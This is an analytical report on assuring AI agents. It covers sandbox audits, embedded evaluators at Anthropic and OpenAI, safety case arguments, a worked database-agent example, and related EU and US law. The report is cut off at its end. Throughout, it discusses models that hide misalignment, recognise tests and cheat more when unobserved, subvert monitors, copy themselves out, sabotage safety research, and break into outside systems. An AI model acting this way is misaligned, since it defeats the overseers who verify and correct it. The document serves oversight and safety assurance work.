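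If an auditor samples 60 of the quarter's 12,000 runs and finds no failures, about 600 runs could still have had an open connection. The company could provide much better evidence by starting every run from one locked template. If the template changed three times during the quarter, the auditor could test the original and each new version, then check that no run had used anything else. This takes only four sets of connection tests, but it depends heavily on the controls over who can edit the template.

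OpenAI's barrier might well have passed at all four levels, because it blocked direct connections. To find an unknown flaw like the one in its package service, the auditor would also have to run a Common Criteria-style attack, in which the assumed attacker is at least as capable as the strongest model the company plans to run behind the barrier.

The PCAOB tells auditors not to use the work of people with little objectivity, however competent they are. If a test partner's staff checked their own sandbox, an outside auditor would therefore have to judge the staff's objectivity before relying on those checks, and would probably repeat some of them.

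### Who gets to look

Until recently, outside evaluators of AI companies mostly tested models and had little opportunity to check internal controls. This began to change after the incidents of summer 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced that a team from METR had started to receive such access. The team's six members have access to internal tools close to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff, according to 春夏冬 (2026) in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can require them to remove some sensitive information, according to Boero (2026) in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman,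 policy chief at Hugging Face, cautions that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

METR's study of whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's research shows how these rights work in practice. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews, studied internal data and took no payment. In auditors' terms, this was inquiry and inspection, plus METR's own analysis of the data. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR had the right to report that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended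 on them.

METR's access to Anthropic's internal data allowed it to disagree with the company in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) compares Anthropic's published account with a private version and other internal data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

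OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on November 16, names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The most detailed public terms are in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce gets six weeks, starting in early December, to study OpenAI's internal alignment tests on a handful of models. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for further access. Transluce says its access is not "employee-like." It accepts no payment and will publish a list of its requests and whether OpenAI agreed to them.

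Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

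| Assessor | Subject | Right to publish | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models | Yes, with no company veto | Require some redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models subvert their developer's controls, and whether anyone would notice | Two reports | Ask for confidential material to be removed, though not merely because a finding is unfavorable |
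| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | One report, with nothing on internal-only models | See the report early and ask for redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a planned test of its monitors | Yes, under OpenAI's general protocols | Redact confidential information and request a delay |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Findings as the work progresses, though mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Redact confidential information and request a delay |

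Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's September principles for assessors included time to fix problems before publication. Software security researchers commonly allow this delay, which is reasonable when publishing a flaw early would help attackers. The delay is harder to justify when assessors find that a claimed limit never existed, since the company's customers may be relying on that limit in the meantime.

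Critics object more to the limits on access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two seem able to talk to employees. If an employee approaches Apollo without prior approval, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

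The objection about Slack has some force for anyone auditing a boundary. OpenAI's employees saw several signs of trouble in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Such signs tend to appear in chat messages and repair tickets long before they reach a formal report, so an auditor who can't read those messages and tickets has to rely on someone to mention the signs.

Redacting a report makes the assessor's judgment harder for readers to check but doesn't change it, whereas limiting the assessor's access can make the judgment wrong. Financial auditors don't publish their working papers either, but PCAOB rules require them to decline to give an opinion, or withdraw, if the company restricts their work. Transluce and Apollo intend to publish findings even when their access is limited, and to explain the limits. That is probably the better choice in such a new field, but readers shouldn't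 treat the result as an audit opinion.

Investors accept an audit opinion without seeing the evidence partly because the PCAOB inspects the auditors, but that safeguard is open to dispute. According to a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026), the recent improvement in the four largest firms' inspection results is astonishing, and could mean that the firms got better or that the regulator became more lenient. Outsiders can't tell which, because the PCAOB's internal processes aren't public.

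Most of the work announced at OpenAI concerns how models behave, so it is evidence about the attempt rate. METR's planned test of the monitors comes closest to an audit of a control. An assessor needs a definite claim to test, and Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that talk of auditing is premature while AI companies make so few claims that anyone could cleanly verify or refute. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building assessments around such claims. Cotra is surely right that there is no settled method for answering a question like whether a model would ever try to undermine its developer. It is much easier to determine whether a test machine could reach the internet last quarter, and an assessor with access to the machines, the change records and the list of runs could start on that now.

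## How AI safety cases combine the two

A safety case is meant to explain how a developer's separate findings add up to a system that is safe enough to use. Those findings can include an auditor's confirmation that a test machine had no route to the internet last quarter and a tester's evidence that the model seldom looks for one.

### Four kinds of argument

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) is the source of much of the vocabulary AI developers use to argue that a system is safe. It proposes that a developer show that the probability of a catastrophe during a fixed period of use is below a threshold, such as 0.1%. It describes four kinds of argument, which the table applies to the agent that corrects customer records.

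| Argument | What the developer claims | Example for the database agent |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The system could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, even with nothing restraining it | The model is too weak to write a working deletion command |
| Control | The system could not cause the harm given the measures around it | The agent's credential cannot delete, and the agent has no other way in |
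| Trustworthiness | The system could cause the harm but consistently behaves as intended | The model follows the rule against deletion |
| Deference | A credible AI adviser judges the system safe | Another model examines the agent and vouches for it |

Enforced constraints are a form of control. In control arguments, Clymer and colleagues assume that some models and users will use their best available strategy for causing harm, which amounts to setting the attempt rate to 1. But their control measures also include monitors, so a control argument may depend heavily on another model's judgment.

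Trustworthiness arguments are a form of behavioral assurance, so they hold only if conditions in use resemble those in the tests and no rare input causes the model to misbehave.

In an inability argument, the evidence that a model cannot do a harm comes from observing the model, because there is no outside mechanism to inspect. A red team, whose members play the attacker, lists ways the model could do the harm, turns them into practice tasks, and trains the model on examples of how to do them. If the model still fails, the team concludes that it lacks the ability. This is stronger than ordinary testing because the training should bring out abilities that the model would not show if merely asked. However, the team must be about as good at finding strategies as real attackers are, and it must argue that later improvements to the model or its tools won't change the result. Deference also depends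 on evidence about behavior, since the adviser needs a trustworthiness argument of its own.

Clymer and colleagues rated sixteen example arguments on how soon developers could use them, how much confidence they could give at best, and whether they would still work for very powerful systems. None got full marks on all three. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely mostly on inability at first, then on control, trustworthiness and finally deference as models improved.

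AISI took a similar view in 2024. It considered capability tests sufficient for the models of that time because they were too weak to pose risks such as an irreversible loss of human control. It expected that much stronger models might need other arguments. Capability tests have since become less informative. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic was less confident than before in its assessment of an internal model, Model 2, because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in capability.

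### What safety engineers would change

Lee and colleagues explain that a traditional safety case relies mostly on deduction. Engineers build a system to a precise specification, the same input produces the same output, and evidence about the parts supports a conclusion about the whole. With AI, developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. They also often have to compare the model with a human or an older system that nobody certified, which shows at most that the model is no worse than that baseline.

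This difficulty applies much more to the model than to a permission check, which should give the same answer to the same request every time. A safety case can therefore use deduction for the agent's boundary and statistics for the agent's behavior. The two need different standards of proof, and certainty about the boundary does not carry over to the model.

AISI expects safety cases to cite red teams that tried to break a safeguard and couldn't, along with evidence that the teams were capable and had good reasons to try hard.

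In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that AI developers have adopted the safety case without enough of the engineering behind it. They argue that an aircraft is safe to use because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash." In their view, too many AI developers begin the safety case when the model is finished and argue that they found nothing wrong with it. They want developers to start the case before development and to record choices such as changing the training to limit what a model can do with dangerous weapons.

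This argument favors constraints that a developer chose in advance for a stated reason. These can include training decisions as well as barriers, since both are design decisions. If the database company decided at the outset that an agent for correcting records never needs to delete them, its safety case has a better basis than one that starts from a thousand harmless test runs.

### The argument in Anthropic's Risk Report

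Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, contains one of the most detailed public arguments of this kind by a developer. It covers the period up to July 15. Its section on misalignment in high-stakes settings is about models that use their access inside an organization to do serious harm on their own initiative.

Anthropic considers eight ways this could happen, including deliberately poor work on safety research, hidden flaws in code, a model copying itself to outside computers, and interference with government decisions. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a critical reading by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, lists all eight.

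Anthropic defines misalignment roughly as a process inside the model that could affect its output and that a fully informed, reasonable person would find clearly objectionable. Misalignment is pervasive if it arises across so many kinds of input that training or testing should reveal it, and context-dependent if it arises only in conditions narrow enough for testers to miss. The argument has eight numbered claims.

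| Claim | Confidence | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Models lack strong covert capabilities, the skills they would need to undermine oversight unseen | "Unlikely" to have them | Capability tests |
| 2. Known misalignment does little expected harm | "Low" | Models' observed behavior |
| 3. No severe, pervasive misalignment exists that Anthropic doesn't know about | "Very unlikely" to exist | Behavior of earlier models, training evidence and alignment tests |
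| 4. Unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment does little expected harm | "Low," with less confidence than Claim 3 | Mostly experience of models' behavior |
| 5. Safeguards would mitigate catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | "Likely" | Safeguards |
| 6. Safeguards would mitigate catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | "Somewhat likely" | Safeguards |
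| 7. The list of threats is good enough | "Sufficient" | Judgment |
| 8. Misalignment that someone engineers on purpose poses little risk | "Low" | Judgment |

Anthropic expresses more confidence about behavior than about safeguards. It also words Claim 3 more strongly than any of its four sub-claims. Anthropic calls unknown pervasive misalignment "unlikely" based on either earlier models or its alignment tests, but only "somewhat unlikely" based on either experiments with deliberately bad training or how it trained these particular models.

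Several moderate reasons can add up to a strong one if they are at least partly independent. The four sub-claims here may share a weakness, because each depends to some extent on Anthropic being able to recognize misalignment. A model that hid its faults well could make earlier models look safe and also pass the alignment tests. The four sub-claims together would then provide little more support than one alone.

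Taken together, the claims would make the risk from the listed threats "very low." Anthropic rated it "low" instead because of increased uncertainty, and Axios reports that the company cited the recent cybersecurity incidents. Those incidents acted as defeaters, meaning they lowered Anthropic's confidence in the argument.

### Taking away one half

Anthropic breaks each kind of risk into three factors:

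risk = chance that the misalignment exists × harm if it does × share of that harm that safeguards fail to stop.

This lets readers ask how much of the conclusion depends on behavior and how much on safeguards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "very unlikely" in Claim 3 means 2% and "somewhat likely" in Claim 6 means that safeguards would stop 60% of the harm. The table leaves out the amount of harm because it is the same in every row.

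| Version of the argument | Chance that pervasive misalignment exists | Share of harm that gets through | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 2% | 40% | 0.8% |
| Without safeguards | 2% | 100% | 2% |
| Without evidence about behavior | 100% | 40% | 40% |

Removing the safeguards makes the result two and a half times worse, while removing the evidence about behavior makes it fifty times worse. The second figure comes from setting the chance that the model is misaligned to 100%. This is a severe assumption, since a lack of evidence that a model is safe doesn't prove it is misaligned, but it is also the assumption in the test for prevention, where the model tries its best to do the forbidden thing.

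Other numbers would change the ratios, but behavioral assurance would probably still make up most of the argument. Without any safeguards, the danger would still be "low" or "very unlikely" under Claims 2, 3 and 4, so the overall risk might still be rated "low." With only the safeguards, Anthropic would be claiming that a misaligned model would "likely" or "somewhat likely" fail to cause a catastrophe, and few people would call that a low risk.

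The two halves also overlap. Claim 1, about covert capabilities, supports the evidence from behavior, because a model that can't hide its misalignment should reveal it in tests. It also supports much of the argument about safeguards, which depends on a misaligned model making several attempts and giving itself away in at least one. As thezvi notes, Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false. A model that was very good at acting unseen would undermine both halves, and Claim 1 itself rests on tests of model behavior.

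Some safeguards depend less on Claim 1. Anthropic's "blocking interventions" include security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), sandboxes, and review of code changes. A closed network stops a connection whether or not anybody understands the model's motives. These measures matter most for harm that Anthropic can't undo, such as a model copying itself to outside computers, because catching one attempt out of several is enough only if the earlier attempts did no lasting damage. thezvi is not persuaded that Anthropic could reliably stop future models from copying themselves out, and wants to see better arguments.

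Anthropic could not replace the behavioral half of its argument with barriers, because several of its eight threats involve work that the model has permission to do. A model with no network connection can still do poor safety research on purpose. File permissions can limit which files it edits but can't guarantee that it edits them honestly. The argument relies on behavior partly because of the jobs Anthropic gives its models.

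All four limitations that Anthropic lists for this argument also concern behavior or capability:

- Models may have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes.
- Abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models grow.
- Evaluation awareness may be more common than it appears.
- Context-dependent misalignment may be more harmful and harder to find than Anthropic expects.

Claim 7 has a different problem, which is that Anthropic chose the eight threats and prepared for them. Its success against them is therefore weaker evidence about threats it didn't think of. According to thezvi, the list is useful, but ruling out these threats doesn't rule out everything else. A database company that lists the routes to its data faces the same objection. It can at least get a list of existing accounts from its server and hosting provider, but nobody has an equivalent list of the ways a capable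 model might do harm.

Anthropic also published Claude's review of the argument, which is close to using deference. According to thezvi, Claude raised the concern that training could have fitted the models to the tests meant to assess them. That objection is useful whoever makes it, but approval from Claude would have been worth little without separate evidence that Claude judges such arguments reliably.

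### What METR reviewed

Three METR researchers reviewed the misalignment argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. Such a review can find a bad inference or an unsupported claim, but it can't establish that a sandbox described in the report was closed in July.

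METR has also shown that an argument can be inadequate even when its conclusion may be right. In February 2026, Anthropic claimed that the catastrophic risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim. When METR reviewed the August version of the report, it agreed that the risk was low.

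METR's verdict on Anthropic's separate sabotage argument for Opus 4.6 was milder. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes the evidence as generally clear but needing more analysis in some places. Readers of each of these reviews have to check whether METR is endorsing the conclusion, the argument for it, or both.

### A safety case for the database agent

The database company has a much smaller problem than Anthropic and can write a tighter argument. Suppose it adopts the 0.1% threshold and makes this claim:

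Between January 1 and March 31, the chance that the agent removes any row or table from the live customer database is below 0.1%.

The case covers a specific model version, prompt, set of tools, credential and sandbox. It assumes that the agent will do about 200 correction jobs in the quarter.

The claim in the boundary branch is that the agent would fail to delete anything even if it tried its best. The evidence is a list of every right the account holds, refused deletions on a copy of the database, and a failed attack on that copy by a model at least as capable as the agent. An engineer with this evidence is justifiably 99% sure that the boundary has no gap.

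The behavior branch argues that the agent seldom tries. The company has run 6,000 varied jobs on a copy where deletion was possible, and the agent never attempted one. By the rule of three, the attempt rate is below 0.05% per job, so the chance of any attempt in 200 jobs is at most

1 − 0.9995²⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

Each branch needs an argument that connects its evidence to its claim. Feakins and colleagues criticize a published AI safety case template for basing the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack directly on evidence, without such an argument. The behavior branch, for example, needs an argument that the 6,000 test jobs resemble the 200 real ones.

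If a gap in the boundary wouldn't make an attempt more likely, the company can multiply 1% by 9.5% to get 0.095%, just under the threshold. This figure is rough because it combines an engineer's degree of belief with a statistical limit. Neither branch alone would meet the threshold, since the boundary branch gives 1% and the behavior branch gives 9.5%.

The behavior branch contributes less as the agent does more work. If the agent did 20,000 jobs a quarter, the same test record would not rule out a near certainty of at least one attempt. The behavior branch would then do almost nothing to lower the total, which would return to about 1%. To get back under the threshold, the company would need about 600,000 clean trials or 99.9% confidence in the boundary. Most companies would find it easier to improve the boundary.

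Next come the defeaters of each branch.

| Branch | Defeater | Evidence that answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | The account inherits a deletion right from another role | A list from the live server that includes inherited rights |
| Boundary | The agent can reach a backup or the hosting account | Failed attempts to reach both from inside the sandbox, and a search of the sandbox for stray passwords |
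| Boundary | Someone changes the account after the inspection | A record of every change, and a forbidden command sent each day to a practice table |
| Behavior | The tests had no jobs that the agent could not finish within its rights | A set of impossible jobs among the 6,000 |
| Behavior | A customer record contains planted instructions | Tests by attackers who adapt to the agent's responses, with as many attempts as the company expects in use |
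| Behavior | The model behaved well because it recognized the tests | Replays of real past jobs, which answer this only in part |
| Both | One bad configuration file loads the wrong prompt and the wrong credential | Separate files under separate staff, and a check of both before every job |

A partly answered defeater should reduce the credit for its branch. In peralice's small experiment, Fable 5.2 cheated about five times as often when nothing told it that the task was a benchmark. If recognizing tests hid the model's attempts to the same extent here, the limit on the attempt rate would rise from 0.05% to 0.25% per job. The chance of an attempt during the quarter would rise to about 39%, and the total risk to about 0.39%, nearly four times the threshold. The engineer would have to be roughly 99.75% sure of the boundary to support the claim.

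The agent's permission to change records is a defeater for the broader claim, which the company might want to make, that customers cannot lose their data. Nothing in either branch rebuts it. The company can have the server limit how many records the agent may change in an hour and write a separate argument for that limit, or it can tell customers that the case covers only deletion.

### Confirmation bias and paperwork

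In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refueling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the people who prepared it had missed the danger. He found that a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" after 30 years of successful flying had undermined their work. People had examined the fuel and hot-air pipes less carefully because of the aircraft's long record.

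Someone who sets out to show that a system is safe tends to find reasons that it is. Clymer and colleagues cite the safety researcher Nancy Leveson's concern that safety cases often omit important threats, and that the people assessing them may not notice. They also cite Haddon-Cave's proposal to turn safety cases into "risk cases," which focus on what could fail. They suggest that outside experts write a risk case, which would be judged alongside the developer's safety case, as in a trial. Regulators would fund enough of this work that the risk case gets at least as much expert effort as the safety case.

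Feakins and colleagues object that Haddon-Cave meant risk cases to replace safety cases, not to accompany them, and that authorities including Britain's Ministry of Defence considered the idea and rejected it. This is a fair correction of the history, but it doesn't show that an organized opponent would be useless. AISI also wants people to search for countercases. The list of defeaters for the database agent would be more convincing if someone outside the project had written it.

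Another objection is that a safety case can become a document written only to satisfy a rule, which safety engineers call "paper safety." Feakins and colleagues think this could happen to AI safety cases unintentionally, because they cover too little of how developers manage risk before a model is finished. They report a related criticism from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks safety cases make developers reason worse and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development.

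That reply describes good practice but doesn't show that developers will follow it. An enforced constraint offers some protection because a reader can ask for a demonstration. If the safety case includes a claim that the server rejects deletion commands, someone can send it one. There is no comparably quick way to check a claim that a model is trustworthy in every relevant situation, so fluent writing can more easily hide weak evidence.

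The same difference matters in a dispute about fixed rules. Clymer and colleagues want regulators to turn guidelines into hard standards where possible, because a general assessment can lack objectivity. Feakins and colleagues reply that safety cases traditionally let the regulator set goals and the operator argue for its own way of meeting them, so turning the case into fixed rules would defeat its purpose. Both can be right about different parts of a case. A regulator could easily check a rule that no test machine reaches an outside address, but a fixed pass mark for a behavior test would give developers a target to train toward.

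### When a case should lapse

An AI safety case stays valid for less time than a traditional one, which is fairly stable until the next design change or certification. Clymer and colleagues propose that an AI safety case cover a fixed period of use, after which the developer needs a new assessment. They also want auditors to withdraw approval immediately if new evidence invalidates the argument.

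The subject of Anthropic's own safety arguments changes quickly. Anthropic's (2025) pilot risk report concentrated on evidence up to August 20 of that year, and covered Claude Opus 4.1 as well as the model it was mainly about, but not Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic issued a new assessment that put the overall risk at "very low, but higher than for previous models." By August 2026 the rating was "low."

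A change seldom invalidates everything in a case. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, distinguishes evidence that is valid from evidence that is applicable. If the database company switches to a new model, its 6,000 test results are still a true record of what the old model did, but they no longer describe the agent in use. The effect depends on what changed:

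| Change | Evidence that no longer applies | Evidence that still applies |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier updates the model | The behavior tests, and the failed attack if the new model is more capable than the attacker was | The list of the account's rights |
| An administrator adds a role to the account | The list of rights and the failed attack | The behavior tests, unless the new right gives the agent new things to try |
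| The agent starts reading customers' emails | The tests with planted instructions, and the search for other routes if reading email needs a new connection | The list of rights on the database |
| Work rises from 200 to 20,000 jobs a quarter | The calculation that joined the branches | All the individual test results |

Shajari proposes automatically reducing an agent's permissions when the evidence for them stops applying, and restoring them when new evidence arrives. After a model update, the database agent might lose permission to change records and only be able to suggest corrections for a person to make. It would regain that permission once the new model passed the tests.

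Reducing an agent's permissions may not stop actions that were already approved. In Shajari's example, a trading agent's approved order is waiting in a queue when market conditions change in a way that the agent's tests did not cover, and the system reduces the agent's trading limit. To prevent the old approval from taking effect, each approval carries the number of the permission state under which the system issued it, say 41. The reduction raises the current number to 42, and the checkpoint that sends out orders rejects any order still marked 41. Shajari tested this with a simulated broker and states that the results concern one setting and do not show that the method prevents harmful behavior in general.

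A rule in the safety case that staff must repeat the tests after an update is only an instruction, and a busy team may overlook it. The company could enforce the rule by having the server refuse changes from any model version that the case doesn't cover. This would still fail if a supplier altered the model without changing its version number. To guard against this, the company would have to get a commitment from the supplier, run the model on its own machines, or rerun some of the behavior tests often enough to catch the difference.

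## What laws and regulators ask for

The database company would write its safety case by choice, because neither EU nor US law requires one for an agent that corrects customer records. Some AI developers have legal duties to manage risks, test their systems and describe them truthfully. These rules seldom distinguish between an enforced limit and an instruction to the model. They differ more from one another in how much proof they require.

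### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act sets its most detailed requirements for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring or credit scoring and AI that performs a safety function in a product. The database agent probably isn't high-risk, but an agent that ranks job applicants would be.

Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 9*, the provider (the company that develops the system) has to deal with risks in this order:

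1. Eliminate or reduce them through design and development, as far as technically feasible.
2. Where appropriate, add mitigation and control measures for the risks it cannot eliminate.
3. Give the organization using the system information and, where appropriate, training.

This order resembles the one for machinery, which puts guards before warnings. But the instructions in the third step are for people, and the list doesn't mention instructions to the model. A provider could reasonably argue that training a model to refuse, or writing its system prompt, is part of design and development. Behavioral assurance would then belong to the first step and rank equal to withholding a permission, or even above it.

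Article 9 also requires providers to test a system before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds." Suppose the provider of the hiring agent decides that the agent may send an applicant's file to the wrong person in fewer than one in 1,000 cases. By the rule of three, showing this takes 3,000 independent trials without a failure. The article sets no number of trials, so a provider might run 100 without a failure and claim to have met the threshold, although that result is compatible with a failure rate of 3%. The requirement does at least stop the provider from choosing the threshold after seeing the results.

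Three other articles bear on the same evidence:

- Article 12 requires that the system can record events automatically throughout its life. A prompt asking the agent to keep notes would not meet this. The article doesn't require tamper-evident records, and elsewhere the Act sets a minimum of six months for keeping them. Anthropic took about seven months to find its January break-in, so a developer that kept transcripts for only the minimum period could have deleted the evidence first.
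- Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively and can halt it with a stop button or something similar. A stop button is an enforced constraint if the system can't disable it. An approval prompt is weaker evidence of effective oversight, given how few dangerous commands Claude Code's testers caught.
- Article 15 requires suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and mentions backup and fail-safe plans. Its attackers are outsiders who exploit the system's weaknesses, for example with misleading inputs. In the incidents of 2026, the attacker was the model itself.

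No regulator can enforce these articles yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law, postponed them. Leaseurope gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for systems embedded in products. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the amendments are in force. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the text of the Omnibus, attributes the postponement partly to delays in preparing the technical standards that providers would follow.

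The Omnibus also bans AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers a system built for another purpose if it can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material and lacks adequate safeguards. A recital, which explains the law but is not binding, lists refusal training and safe prompt design alongside filters and usage restrictions as possible safeguards. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the material, even when users try to get around them in foreseeable ways.

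Here the legislators list instructions and barriers together and ask for a result. This approach is defensible for image generators, because testers can safely try thousands of requests and see each output. It works less well for harms that nobody can safely test for, or where even one failure is unacceptable.

### General-purpose models

Separate rules cover general-purpose models such as Claude and GPT. Under Article 55, developers of the most powerful ones must reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the models from cyberattack and evaluate them, including by adversarial testing. One way to comply is to follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers can also comply in other ways.

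The Code's safety and security chapter lists various mitigations, including cleaner training data, refusal training, input and output filters, and gradual release. It requires more proof than Article 9 does. A developer must test whether its mitigations work as planned, whether someone could bypass or disable them, and how likely their effectiveness is to change. The more the developer relies on a mitigation to judge a risk acceptable, the more thorough the testing must be, which is close to the engineer's idea of credit.

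The developer must also send the Commission a report, in effect a short safety case, that explains why the remaining risks are acceptable and under what conditions that explanation would no longer hold.

Enforced constraints appear more clearly in the chapter's security measures. These include sandboxes around models to protect against insider threats, and the insider can be the model itself. The measures mainly protect the model's weights from theft, including by a model that copies its own weights elsewhere. They are less suited to stopping a model that breaks into another company without copying its weights.

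In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Trinity College Dublin researcher Harshvardhan Pandit wants regulators to clarify which mitigations they could require. He suggests cutting off a model's internet access until its developer has fixed the safety problems. Such a rule would specify an enforced constraint, a choice the Code mostly leaves to the developer.

### What the Commission can inspect

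Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market, and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out what an evaluation may involve. The Commission can ask for a model's weights and source code, access to the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer stop logging the Commission's activity, so that the developer can't watch the evaluation.

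On paper, the Commission's powers go well beyond what OpenAI has granted its outside assessors. They would let an inspector repeat a check instead of reading about it. A sandbox run by a testing partner may not count as infrastructure "used for hosting" a model, but the regulation's list of what the Commission may request is not exhaustive.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work. When it judges their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with a developer over at least the previous 12 months. This may count against some of the people who know these systems best, since groups such as METR and Apollo Research get their access by agreement with the developers.

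In an emergency, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It needs only a prima facie finding (one that the evidence supports at first sight) that the developer broke the law.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

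The framework must cover the developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The developer chooses the safeguards. A developer that relies on training may say so in its framework, while one that promises a closed network for every test risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it leaves the network open. The drawback is that a vague framework is harder to violate than a precise one.

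Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition mostly covers incidents in which someone has died or been hurt, or a catastrophic risk has materialized. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to elicit such behavior. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would probably have to qualify as deception of this kind. Lawyers could dispute whether a hacking exercise is a test designed to elicit deception.

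SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it. It excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. Anthropic sincerely but mistakenly believed that its test network was closed. If it had published that belief as a safety claim covered by the law, it would also have had to show that the belief was reasonable, which would have been hard without testing the connection.

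New York's comparable law, the RAISE Act, is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

### A reasonable basis

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a US ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Its substantiation doctrine, which goes back to a 1972 case about a sunburn treatment sold by Pfizer, requires a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. An honest belief isn't enough, and a company that lacked a reasonable basis can break the rule even if its claim later turns out to be true.

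The amount of evidence required depends on the type of claim and product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and what experts in the field would expect. A company that says "tests prove" something must have tests that prove it.

The FTC has applied these principles to claims about barriers and to claims about what a model does. In 2020 it alleged that Zoom had advertised end-to-end encryption, which should prevent even Zoom from seeing a video call, but had kept keys that could have let it see calls. In 2025 it alleged that Workado had advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when it was right only 53% of the time on general text. Both companies settled, so neither case produced a court ruling.

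Now suppose an AI developer tells customers, "Our agents run in a sealed environment." Customers would probably take this to mean that no agent can reach anything outside, including agents in tests that a partner hosts. If the claim is false, outsiders could suffer a cyberattack, and a basic check costs almost nothing. Both facts raise the amount of evidence the developer should have. The doctrine would suggest roughly these answers:

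| Evidence the developer had beforehand | Is it a reasonable basis? |
|---|---|
| A prompt that tells agents not to use the internet | No. It supports only the claim that the developer gives this instruction |
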